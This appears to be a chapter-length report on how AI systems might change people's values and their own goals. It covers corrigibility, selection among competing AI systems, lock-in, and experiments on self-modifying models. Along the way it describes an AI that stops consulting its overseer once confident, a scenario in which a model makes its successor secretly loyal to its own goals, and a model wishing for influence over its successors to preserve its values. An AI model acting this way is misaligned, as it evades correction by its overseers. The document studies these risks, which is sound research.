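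People may also reward an AI for taking over their judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In some, users asked Claude to decide whether a partner or relative was a bad person, and it gave a firm verdict instead of asking what mattered to them. Severe cases of any kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

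Developers who train a model on immediate approval could therefore teach it to do more of what its users will regret. Systems that learn from behaviour rather than follow present wishes have this problem too. When people return for more verdicts, such a system might infer that they want someone else to decide.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about how a responsive system would develop. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, understand what it is doing and stay in control of it. He argues that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible over time, so its builders don't have to make it perfectly corrigible at the start.

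An ordinary agent that preserves its goals will also pass on any mistakes in them, whereas a corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. The corrigible agent may understand those preferences imperfectly, but it needs very little understanding to know that the overseer would want the errors fixed. Many imperfect starting points therefore lead to the same outcome, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a basin of attraction.

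The argument depends on why the system accepts correction. Christiano describes a system that cares about what its overseer wants in the short term, including being able to switch it off. If a system instead accepts correction only because it thinks it shares the overseer's long-term values, a small difference between those values could turn the two into opponents. He thinks a system that learns values by observing people could fail in this way, because its model of them will never be exactly right.

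Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that builders can correct only the faults they can detect. Gillen imagines engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake, although the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They soon fix every leak that appears on the lake, and further tests then teach them little about the storm. Likewise, engineers might remove every visible fault from an AI before it has redesigned itself or thought hard about its own motives, and miss faults that appear only afterwards. For instance, an AI might do whatever it imagines a wise overseer would approve of, but consult this overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It would pass every early test, then stop consulting the overseer once it thought it knew as much as the overseer.

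An AI that wanted to help might not foresee this change any better than its engineers did. Training can also remove a bad behaviour without removing its cause, and the engineers then lose their evidence of the problem. Gillen grants that better testing improves the odds, but thinks the approach is almost certain to fail without a much better theory of how AI systems change. His argument doesn't fully support that confidence, because it relies on his sense of how many hidden faults are plausible, which he acknowledges is hard to estimate without bias.

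Christiano expects smarter systems to be better at predicting what an overseer would object to, so that builders will see evidence of success or failure long before superintelligence. He concedes that a system that learns corrigibility in training could still fail in unfamiliar situations, and he calls his account simplified and informal. There is little direct evidence either way. Max Harms, a researcher who wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, said in a podcast interview that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

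In the feedback model, the basin could keep a system's original aims from changing patients' values much, but it couldn't stop the system's side effects from changing them. A very corrigible system has a large b. If it closes 90% of the gap each round while patients close 3%, they meet at about 0.03, so the system's original aims hardly affect the patients. But it may also affect them in ways unrelated to its aims, as the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. If these side effects push patients' values by 0.02 a round, the patients and the system will move together at about 0.019 a round, or nearly 2 units in 100 rounds. The more faithfully the system follows people, the less it resists this drift.

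Christiano would answer that overseers don't want an AI to manipulate them, so a corrigible system would avoid manipulating them. This covers deliberate manipulation, which a system can recognise and reject. It is less clear how such a system would treat effects that nobody intended, or that people welcome once their values have changed.

### Which influences are legitimate

The hospital system can't avoid influencing its patients. It has to describe some treatment first, and if it said nothing, rumours and relatives would influence them instead. It therefore matters which changes in values are legitimate, a question Nora Ammann examines in *The Value Change Problem*. She argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes to them are problematic, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how they change. AI could do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing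 legitimate ones.

Legitimacy in this sense concerns how a value changes, not whether the new value is good. Two people might both come to love jazz, one after years of listening with friends and the other because a company secretly conditioned them to. Loving jazz is fine in both cases. Ammann proposes judging such changes by how far people determine them for themselves. A patient has a great deal of control if they ask to meet families with experience of home nursing, hear about bad deaths as well as good ones, and can change course afterwards. They have very little if their system shows them only peaceful deaths at home because home nursing costs less.

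Self-determination doesn't settle every case. Someone might freely sign an agreement that binds their future self, who then objects to it. A person might also choose an experience, such as joining a religious order, because it will change what they want in ways they can't foresee. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds conditions, including that people's changing values rest on good evidence and that people endorse them on reflection. Reflection can't be the only test, though, because a sufficiently thorough manipulation would also change what people endorse when they reflect. It would help to also ask them before the change, while they could still refuse.

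Another useful test is whether the same method could as easily have produced the opposite value. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made people stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions, so the direction of the change came from the instructions and not from anything people had learned about right and wrong. A good account of what dying at home is like would be harder to reverse, because its effect depends on facts. The test is imperfect because the hospital system would be a very skilled persuader, and a skilled persuader can select true facts to support either side.

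In Carlsmith's account, Lewis draws a related distinction between teaching and conditioning. A father who raises his son to believe it is noble to die for one's country is teaching him if the father believes it too, and conditioning him if the father merely finds the belief useful. Lewis compares the first father to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. For Lewis, the difference depends on an objective morality that binds both parent and child. Without one, Carlsmith suggests, Lewis would see even well-meaning builders as imposing their own preferences on later generations.

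People who don't share Lewis's view of morality can still keep part of the distinction. Builders can require the system to tell patients how it expects its advice to affect them and to give them a real chance to disagree. That limits the system to influences that still work when people know about them, but it doesn't protect patients who can no longer understand what the system tells them.

A strict ban on influence could do harm too. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold consider an AI that allocates a health system's resources more fairly than people do, which takes some discretion away from senior doctors. They worry that machines that hold people to higher moral standards could leave them in "a well-curated moral zoo", where they don't notice the limits on their freedom. But they also point out that losing the freedom to keep slaves or send children to work in factories was progress.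 If the AI found that doctors routinely gave less pain relief to some groups of patients, and didn't tell them because it might change their values, it would help preserve a prejudice that many of them might have given up had they known.

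## Competition and selection among advanced AI systems

A hospital system that treats its patients well may still lose ground to one that treats them worse. Suppose many AI systems run hospitals, and each puts part of its income into more hospitals and computers. Nearly all of them also pay nurses to sit with frightened patients at night, which patients value but which brings in no money. A few systems, which own 1% of the hospitals, put this money into growth instead. They grow 2% faster than the rest in each cycle of earning and reinvesting. After n cycles,

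faster systems' share / slower systems' share = (1/99) × 1.02ⁿ

The shares are equal when 1.02ⁿ reaches 99, after about 232 cycles.

| Cycles | Share owned by the faster systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 232 | 50% |
| 348 | 91% |
| 464 | 99% |

Night nurses become rare in this example even though no system changes its goals, attacks a rival or aims to make them rare. The cause is selection, which happens whenever systems differ, the differences affect how fast the systems gain resources or copy themselves, and the copies inherit the differences.

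If the faster systems start with a millionth of the hospitals, they own half after about 698 cycles, only three times the earlier 232. The length of a cycle can matter more than the starting share. The 232 cycles take 232 years if the systems grow by putting up buildings once a year, but under eight months if they grow by copying software once a day.

The slower systems can keep growing while their share of the total falls. If they grow 3% per cycle, their holdings increase about 950-fold over 232 cycles, while their share drops from 99% to 50%. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a group can lose a competition this way without dying out. He would still call it a disaster if the losers were the ones with lives worth living, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that the losers could have put to better use. He also doubts that the losers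 could protect their property forever.

Farming may have spread through competition. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and nobody had chosen this path for humanity. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition leads the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad, but it would be good only by luck.

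### What competition might remove

Bostrom imagines people who have copied their minds into software. One of them stops doing arithmetic because a specialised program does it more cheaply, then hires other programs to put thoughts into words and make personal decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually, the economy might be full of brilliant programs, none of them conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because love, jokes and music take time away from work.

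Selection hasn't made most people today try to have as many descendants as possible. A man with that goal would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and few men do. Bostrom's explanation is that human desires evolved in different conditions and haven't had time to adapt. Software could adapt much faster, because it can copy itself almost instantly and the copies don't need time to mature. The number of minds could then grow faster than the economy until the average mind earned barely enough to keep running, and any mind that spent much on music would be outcompeted.

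Music might survive as a way to display fitness, much as peacocks have extravagant tails because only fit ones can grow them. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because there are more direct ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already prefer a bank statement to an expensive watch as evidence of wealth, and an advanced mind could hire an auditor to inspect its own workings.

He offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, and it depends on the things we value being a handicap in competition. If patients chose hospitals because they employed night nurses, those hospitals would grow faster and selection would spread the practice. A forecaster therefore needs to know both that systems will compete and what the competition rewards.

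### Whether intelligence is the only aim that lasts

Nick Land thinks competition ultimately rewards intelligence. Agents with different goals seek intelligence as a means to achieve them. In Land's view, selection turns it into a final goal, so that the growth of intelligence is the only aim that lasts.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post, defends this view. It accepts that a paperclip maker could exist, and that a system devoted to intelligence might not care about people. But it argues that the paperclip maker would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, keep valuing paperclips after learning that it does so only by an accident of training, and reject rewrites that would make its motives more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence itself would overtake it, according to the post, because they would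 avoid these burdens.

Even a tiny disadvantage matters if the competition lasts long enough. If rivals that valued intelligence itself gained 0.01% per cycle on a paperclip maker, and started with 1% of all resources, they would own half after about 46,000 cycles. But the paperclip maker might not be slower at all, because it could put everything into intelligence until it had no rivals left, and only then make paperclips. A system that valued intelligence would also have to keep working out what "intelligence" meant as its understanding changed. One reader of the post added that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, such as exploring different kinds of mathematics. If so, Land could be right about which system would win, and we would still know very little about what it would do.

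Another reader doubted that intelligence always wins, noting that ants are very successful. The reader argued that if software can copy itself using almost no resources, competition might favour huge numbers of simple programs that change quickly. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

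The best evidence in the post comes from human history. People who evolved to explore the next valley now map radiation left over from the early universe. This suggests that drives broaden as understanding grows, but human drives have broadened in many directions, including monastic life and casino gambling. The author says it would count against the view if, for example, self-modifying systems protected the odd goals they inherited, or systems with narrow goals regularly beat those that pursue intelligence.

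*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another forum post, argues that every agent really has only one goal, to exist in a competitive world. This confuses what selection rewards with what a system wants. Selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people who use contraception to avoid pregnancy really do want to avoid it.

### Whether competition rewards having many values

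*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes evolution as producing minds with many values rather than a single goal. Hunger, fear and affection each guide behavior in different circumstances, so an animal approaching food will run when it hears a twig crack. Conflict between these values keeps any one of them from being pursued to an extreme. The paper presents this as a strength, and predicts that a system devoted only to making paperclips would be too inflexible to spread beyond a small niche.

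It also argues that a mind needs many values to pick out what is relevant, because a single goal can't determine what deserves attention. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the game could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, too many for any computer to examine, and real life offers far more possibilities.

However, a system can pursue a single goal without checking every possibility. Chess programs aim only to win. They use shortcuts to estimate which positions are promising, and they beat every human. Chess is a small niche, though, and nobody knows whether a single-minded system could find shortcuts that work as well in the rest of the world. And a system with many values wouldn't necessarily be good for people. A hospital system, for example, could flexibly balance growth, security and its scientific reputation without caring about any of its patients.

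The paper's argument about present competition is stronger. Organisms had to survive on their own, while AI systems spread because users find them useful. This tends to make them eager to please, sometimes harmfully so, but according to the paper, nothing about it would give them a drive to dominate. That is reassuring when the people a system affects can stop using it, but less so when someone else chooses the system. A hospital's owners, for example, might pick the one that earns the most money, whatever patients think. A system that controls its own money and computers may not need anyone to choose it in order to spread.

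### What could stop selection

Perfect copying would prevent greedier variants from arising by mistake, but it would not solve the problem. In the hospital example, the faster systems are there from the start, and perfect copying would help them pass on their advantage. Bostrom adds that new variants can also come from learning, growth and new combinations of parts. Preventing all of these might require a society that bans experiments and enhancement, which he thinks would be bad in itself.

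He prefers to change what competition rewards. In the hospital example, a tax of just under 2% per cycle on the faster systems' property would cancel their advantage, and the night nurses would keep their jobs. But a country with this tax would probably grow more slowly than one without it, so selection would start again between countries. A country that expected this might abolish the tax long before it fell behind.

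Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" can keep selection under control. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. It could still let its members live in very different ways. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one would have no outside rival to defeat it.

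Rivals might also limit their competition by agreement. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places in the 1970s, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They enforced the rules without an outside authority.

Agreements are harder to reach when one side may grow strong enough to break them. Suppose two countries both believe that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 without fighting, but the extra land might make the stronger country strong enough to demand the rest. One proposal is for the two sides to build a machine together to enforce their treaty, but each would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote a program for nuclear inspections that looked honest to anyone who read it but could confirm an object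 as a nuclear weapon when it contained only a little nuclear material. A country could use it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

AI systems might be able to prove their intentions by sharing their code, but Assadi warns that they may not understand their own code much better than people understand their brains. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, considers lasting cooperation between competing superintelligences "highly improbable". Inoue is more hopeful about a network in which AI systems, companies and people depend on one another, because each would lose if the network collapsed. The AI systems would then have a reason to protect the network, but this would give them a reason to protect people only while the network depended on people.

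A group could also ignore its rivals if defence became much easier than attack. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong agreements or a strong advantage for defence. Suppose a world government has a 40% chance, strong agreements have a 40% chance if there is no world government, and a strong advantage for defence has a 40% chance if there is neither. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are absent, its chance is at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular number, but few people could honestly give estimates that make the chance of an evolutionary future negligible.

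### How long a dominant power could last

A singleton that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have stopped selection for only a small part of the future. *AGI and lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could make a dominant power last much longer. According to the paper, people with AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any values and build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

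Digital storage can be extremely durable. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of a document, and each has a one in a thousand chance of damage in any year. Every year, it compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. It can lose the document only if at least six copies are damaged in the same year, which has a chance of about 5 in 10¹⁶. Over a trillion years, the total risk is about 1 in 2,000. Human institutions also change because their members die and the next generation disagrees with them. Assadi notes that AGI systems needn't age, and that people might be able to reset them to an earlier version if their goals drifted.

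But this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, while a single attacker or design fault could damage all eleven at once. Keeping the document intact also doesn't settle what its words mean, as the example of the system that had to cure dropsy shows.

The LessWrong post on selection objects that even a dominant system would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it didn't fully understand. The author later added that Rome and the British Empire each dominated a large part of the world, then weakened and broke up into parts that began to compete. This is a good argument that a dominant system would have to stay intelligent, but it doesn't show that the system's goals would have to change, because a paperclip maker could study every threat for the sake of its paperclips. Rome's emperors also died and couldn't leave exact copies of themselves in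 charge, as an AI might. Contact with another civilisation might be a greater danger, and Finnveden has pointed out that competition would start again whenever civilisations from different planets met.

Even if lock-in is technically possible, someone would first have to gain enough control. Assadi observes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That last figure seems too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about three-quarters. The rest of the world might still be able to resist, especially if it had nuclear weapons.

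Controlling one crucial resource might be enough instead. In a conversation published by the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's space launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could use this lead to lock rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back.

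### When a system's own goals matter

A system's final goals have more influence on the future if the competition ends quickly. Suppose one hospital system reinvests all its income and grows 5% per cycle, while another spends a fifth of its income on comforting patients and grows 4%. If they start at the same size, the second is about 9% smaller than the first after ten cycles, half its size after 72, and less than a hundredth of its size after 500.

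If one system gains lasting control after ten cycles, an observer should study that system's goals to predict the future. Generosity would have been only a small disadvantage over so few cycles, so the winner could easily be generous. If many systems compete for 500 cycles, the conditions that allow a system to grow will be much more useful for prediction than the builders' intentions.

The generous system could also reinvest everything now and comfort patients later, when no rival could threaten it. Assadi describes this as one way for a group to keep values that competition would otherwise eliminate. While it waited, the system would behave like one that cared only about growth, so selection couldn't favour either over the other. If its goals hadn't changed by the time it was safe, they would then affect its behaviour again.

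The wait might last tens of billions of years. One suggestion is that rivals won't be safe from one another until the expansion of the universe cuts groups of galaxies off from each other. Until then, every patient would get whatever care made the system grow fastest.

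## What experiments on self-modifying AI systems have found

Researchers have begun giving AI systems some control over their own design and recording what changes. None of these systems is close to a superintelligence, and most can rewrite only a small part of themselves, but the experiments do test some of the arguments about goals, drift and attractors.

A system built on a language model has roughly three layers that someone could change. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The second is the ordinary code around the model, including the tools the system uses and the programs it writes. The third is the system prompt, the written instructions the system receives before it starts work. If the hospital system worked this way, a new line in its prompt might tell it to offer home nursing, new code might schedule the nurses, and new weights might change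 how it reasons about everything.

### Letting models rewrite their instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts while their weights stayed fixed. Each run started with an empty prompt. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It could then adopt the draft and leave a note for the next version, reject the draft and try again, or declare that no further change would help.

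Each model worked under three directions. The first was to create a better version of itself, using its own definition of "better". The second was to make itself happier. The third, which Stroganov calls freedom mode, set no goal and allowed the model to do anything it liked, including nothing. Each model ran three times under each direction, for a total of 54 runs, nearly all with a limit of 20 rounds.

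Stroganov counted a run as converged when the model declared that it had finished. The table gives the number of converged runs out of three.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 9 |
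| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 9 |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on its directions. The two Claude models always stopped, on average after about three rounds. Claude Opus rejected 72% of its own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 4%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop.

Freedom mode converged most often, and Stroganov suggests that unconstrained self-modification may be more stable than directed self-modification. The result could also reflect how easily a model can stop in each mode. A model with no goal has no standard to meet before it stops. Models could also stop under the other two directions, but their task was never clearly complete.

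The models that kept going did so in different ways. GPT-4o's prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words, but roughly 30% of its distinct words were new in each round. In one rewrite, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", while the prompt kept its eight sections. When Gemini tried to become happier, it gave itself a series of characters. As the Gardener, it rejected the Weaver because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and a later version rejected the Gardener because managing a garden is a burden. In one run the Weaver appeared three times and the Gardener four. An attractor can be a loop like this or a single stable state, and an observer who saw only two or three rounds might mistake the loop for progress.

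Stroganov also checked whether the rewrites in improvement mode made the models' answers better. Each model that had written the prompts also served as the judge. It compared an answer written under the old prompt with one written under the new prompt, without being told which was which. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. For GPT-4o, the judge had no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. For GPT-5.1, it preferred the old prompt's answer in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new prompt's in only 3. The new prompt did best with Claude Opus, winning 7 of 10 comparisons, though most of the Claude models' wins came from their first rewrite. A better judge might have detected differences that these judges missed.

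The models also treated a single test conversation as decisive. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be luck. Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes the agent can predict exactly what each change will do, but these models often couldn't tell what a change had done even after making it.

### The values in the prompts

All six models settled on values that sound good for other people. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. So did helpfulness, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts from freedom mode for words about domination, deception and seeking power, and found none.

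The three shared values are weak evidence that reasoning leads different minds to the same values, because the models shared much of their training text and their makers had already trained them to be helpful assistants. The values were also present from the first prompt. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than they matched any other model's. The models seem to have written down values they already had.

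The wording of those values was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped at least one of four groups of value words, covering honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shorter prompt doesn't mention being helpful, but in Sonnet's own tests it worked as well as a 50-word version. Stroganov's study measured only the values that the prompts stated, which may not match how the models behaved.

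GPT-4o kept its talk of values through 100 rewrites, but those rewrites had no effect that the judge could detect. This makes its long run less reassuring, because values that persist through changes in wording might not survive a change in how a system thinks.

The happiness runs were more worrying. Only 31% of their prompts mentioned the user, compared with 99% in improvement mode. In one run, GPT-4o's prompts stopped mentioning that it was an AI by the tenth round, and by the end they described finding joy in "the boundless dance of existence". No model adopted a hostile goal, but most stopped writing about the people they were supposed to serve. If the hospital's builders told their system to look after its own wellbeing, its instructions could stop mentioning patients in the same way.

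### Values that show up in code

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested how values affect a system's work. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, spent 15 rounds improving a program for a task such as packing circles into a square or playing the puzzle game 2048. Each round lasted up to 30 minutes, and only the agent's saved code and notes carried over to the next. The agent's weights stayed fixed, and Liang and colleagues restored its value statement at the start of every round so that the statement couldn't drift.

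The experiment used four value statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The "openness" statement was an instruction to prefer bold changes, and the "conservation" statement was an instruction to reuse proven methods. The other two drew on self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power, and self-transcendence, which covers concern for others. For comparison, some agents had no value statement, and others had off-topic text of a similar length. Each of these six setups ran ten times on each of six tasks, for a total of 360 runs.

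Liang and colleagues measured the effects with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run with a given statement scores higher than a run without values, minus the chance that it scores lower. Delta is 0 if the two chances are equal and 1 if the run with the statement always scores higher. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.38 means that the run with the statement scores higher about 69% of the time. The p-value is roughly how often randomly shuffling the labels would produce a difference in average scores at least as large as the one observed.

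| Statement, compared with no values | Cliff's delta | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | under 0.001 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.65 |
| Off-topic text | −0.06 | 0.36 |

The gap between openness and conservation was larger (delta = 0.58). On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run. The openness agents all chose freer search methods and wrote an average of 1,771 lines of code, compared with 395 for the conservation agents.

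The results for single tasks were much less consistent. Only 5 of the 24 comparisons between a value statement and no values were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. No statement made a significant difference in the task of finding equations to fit data. Off-topic text significantly worsened scores in the game 2048, which is hard to explain except by chance or some effect of extra text. The advantage of openness over conservation also disappeared when a cheaper model, Claude Haiku, did the work.

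What the agents built is stronger evidence about behaviour than the values in Stroganov's prompts. However, these "values" are mostly styles of working, and a system could be bold or careful in pursuing almost any final goal.

The agents' early choices also stayed in the code that later rounds inherited. For each program, Liang and colleagues found the five most similar programs and counted how many came from agents with the same statement. On the polygon problem, the share was 20% after one round and 33% after 15 rounds, compared with about 15% expected by chance. After they adjusted for program length, it was 20% at both points, so most of the growing difference was in how much code the agents wrote.

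In a further experiment on the polygon problem, the agents could edit their own value statements. The gap between the best and worst average scores shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Openness agents did worse than before, and conservation agents did better. According to a preliminary reading, the statements had grown to several times their original length and filled up with details of the task.

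Similar scores don't prove that the agents had come to share values. But, strikingly, general statements turned into advice about one problem. If the hospital system could edit its values while its managers graded it on bed numbers, a statement about caring for patients might slowly turn into instructions for managing beds. This would illustrate, on a small scale, the worry that the goals most likely to survive redesign are the ones that help a system succeed.

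### An index of drift

To correct drift, someone first has to notice it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's present output with its original output. It combines four measurements, each designed to run from 0 for no change to 1:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × overall pattern

The model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the first measurement is the distance between the two answers' lists. The second compares how often each word appears, the third compares features such as length and number of lines, and the fourth compares the spread of recent answers with the spread at the start. Sahoo and colleagues weighted the four measurements to match human judgements of which answers had drifted. The process stops if the resulting index exceeds 0.44.

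The test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model received a new prompt with a list of the problems in its last answer and a request for a better one. The paper calls the result an improved model, but the procedure it describes revises prompts and answers without retraining the weights. Scores rose by 18% in coding, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35.

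Despite its name, the index measures changes in text, not goals. If the hospital system's advice changes from "do not send this patient home" to "do send this patient home", the four measurements might be 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05, giving an index of about 0.04, far below the limit. If the system instead gives its original advice in another language and as a list, the measurements might be 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The index would then be about 0.54, which would stop the process even though the advice was the same. A system whose final goal had changed would score 0 if it still had reasons to give the same answers.

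Sahoo and colleagues' own results include a milder version of this problem. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 rule violations, 91 of them fabrications, while the average index for those tasks stayed well below the limit. A separate check for broken rules found the violations, but it works only for rules that someone can write down, and "use valid Python" is easier to write as a rule than "care about patients". Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that the index can't detect a fault that was there from the start.

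An important strength of the index is that it compares each version with the first one, so it can detect a large change that builds up over many small steps. But the results don't establish that the safeguards kept drift low, because Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards. The paper also gives two inconsistent figures for how often the process settled down, 27.5% and 91.5% of tasks.

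### Where long conversations end up

A system can move towards an attractor even if nobody changes its instructions, code or weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Researchers connected two copies of the model, told them they could talk about anything, and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other at length, and by the end most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji (one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji) or blank messages.

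Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that nobody had intentionally trained the model towards it. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations in tests that gave it particular tasks, including harmful ones. One of these conversations began with a plan for a criminal network and ended with lines in the style of Zen poetry.

When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the blissful stage. Reaching that stage therefore depended on a rule that kept them talking. The Claude models in Stroganov's study also stopped early, so nobody knows what their prompts would have become if the models had been required to continue for 100 rounds.

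The attractor also changed in later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 tests, reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 35% of those between copies of Opus 4. Copies of Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. *Section 7*, a related set of notes, reports that copies of Claude Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and that 55% of their conversations ended in coherent loops of self-reference.

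These models came out within about a year of one another, and their developers changed the weights between releases. Someone who studied only Opus 4 might have predicted that AI systems left to themselves would drift towards mysticism, but that prediction would have failed after a few redesigns.

### Changing the weights

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers wanted. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

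A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding stories and articles about badly behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On topics the added text didn't cover, the examples of well-behaved AI still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the examples of badly behaved AI made no difference.

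Tice and colleagues then trained all the models to be safe and helpful assistants. When also prompted to be safe and helpful, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The effect of changing a system's weights can therefore reverse at the next stage of training, which makes the result of a long series of changes harder to forecast.

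People chose the text in this experiment, but a system that trained its own successor could use the same method. It might not need much text, or need to add it early in training. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of the original training, the finished assistant made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples appeared throughout.

However, choosing between two written options is closer to stating a value than acting on it, and these models were too weak for realistic tests of how they act. The good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow kind of harm starts behaving badly much more widely.

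Some current models express a mild wish to influence their successors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in interviews about its circumstances, the model said it would like some input into future models so that its values could continue, but explicitly rejected having a veto. Its wish for input fits the argument that a system has reasons to preserve its goals. But the model only stated this wish, and Anthropic's training may have taught it to reject a veto.

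### From dozens of rounds to thousands

No study in this group let a system change its own weights round after round while researchers measured what each version did.

| Study | What changed | Who or what made the changes | Length | Evidence about values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroganov | Instructions | The model | Up to 20 rounds, once 101 | Stated in prompts |
| Liang and colleagues | Code, and in one experiment value statements | The agent | 15 rounds | Shown in the programs it built |
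| Sahoo and colleagues | Prompts and answers | The model and an automatic procedure | Up to 20 rounds | Shown indirectly, in changes to answers and broken rules |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Only the conversation | Two copies of the model | 30 turns, or up to 50 in other tests | Stated and shown in conversation |
| Tice and colleagues | Weights | Researchers | One course of training, in stages | Choices in written scenarios |

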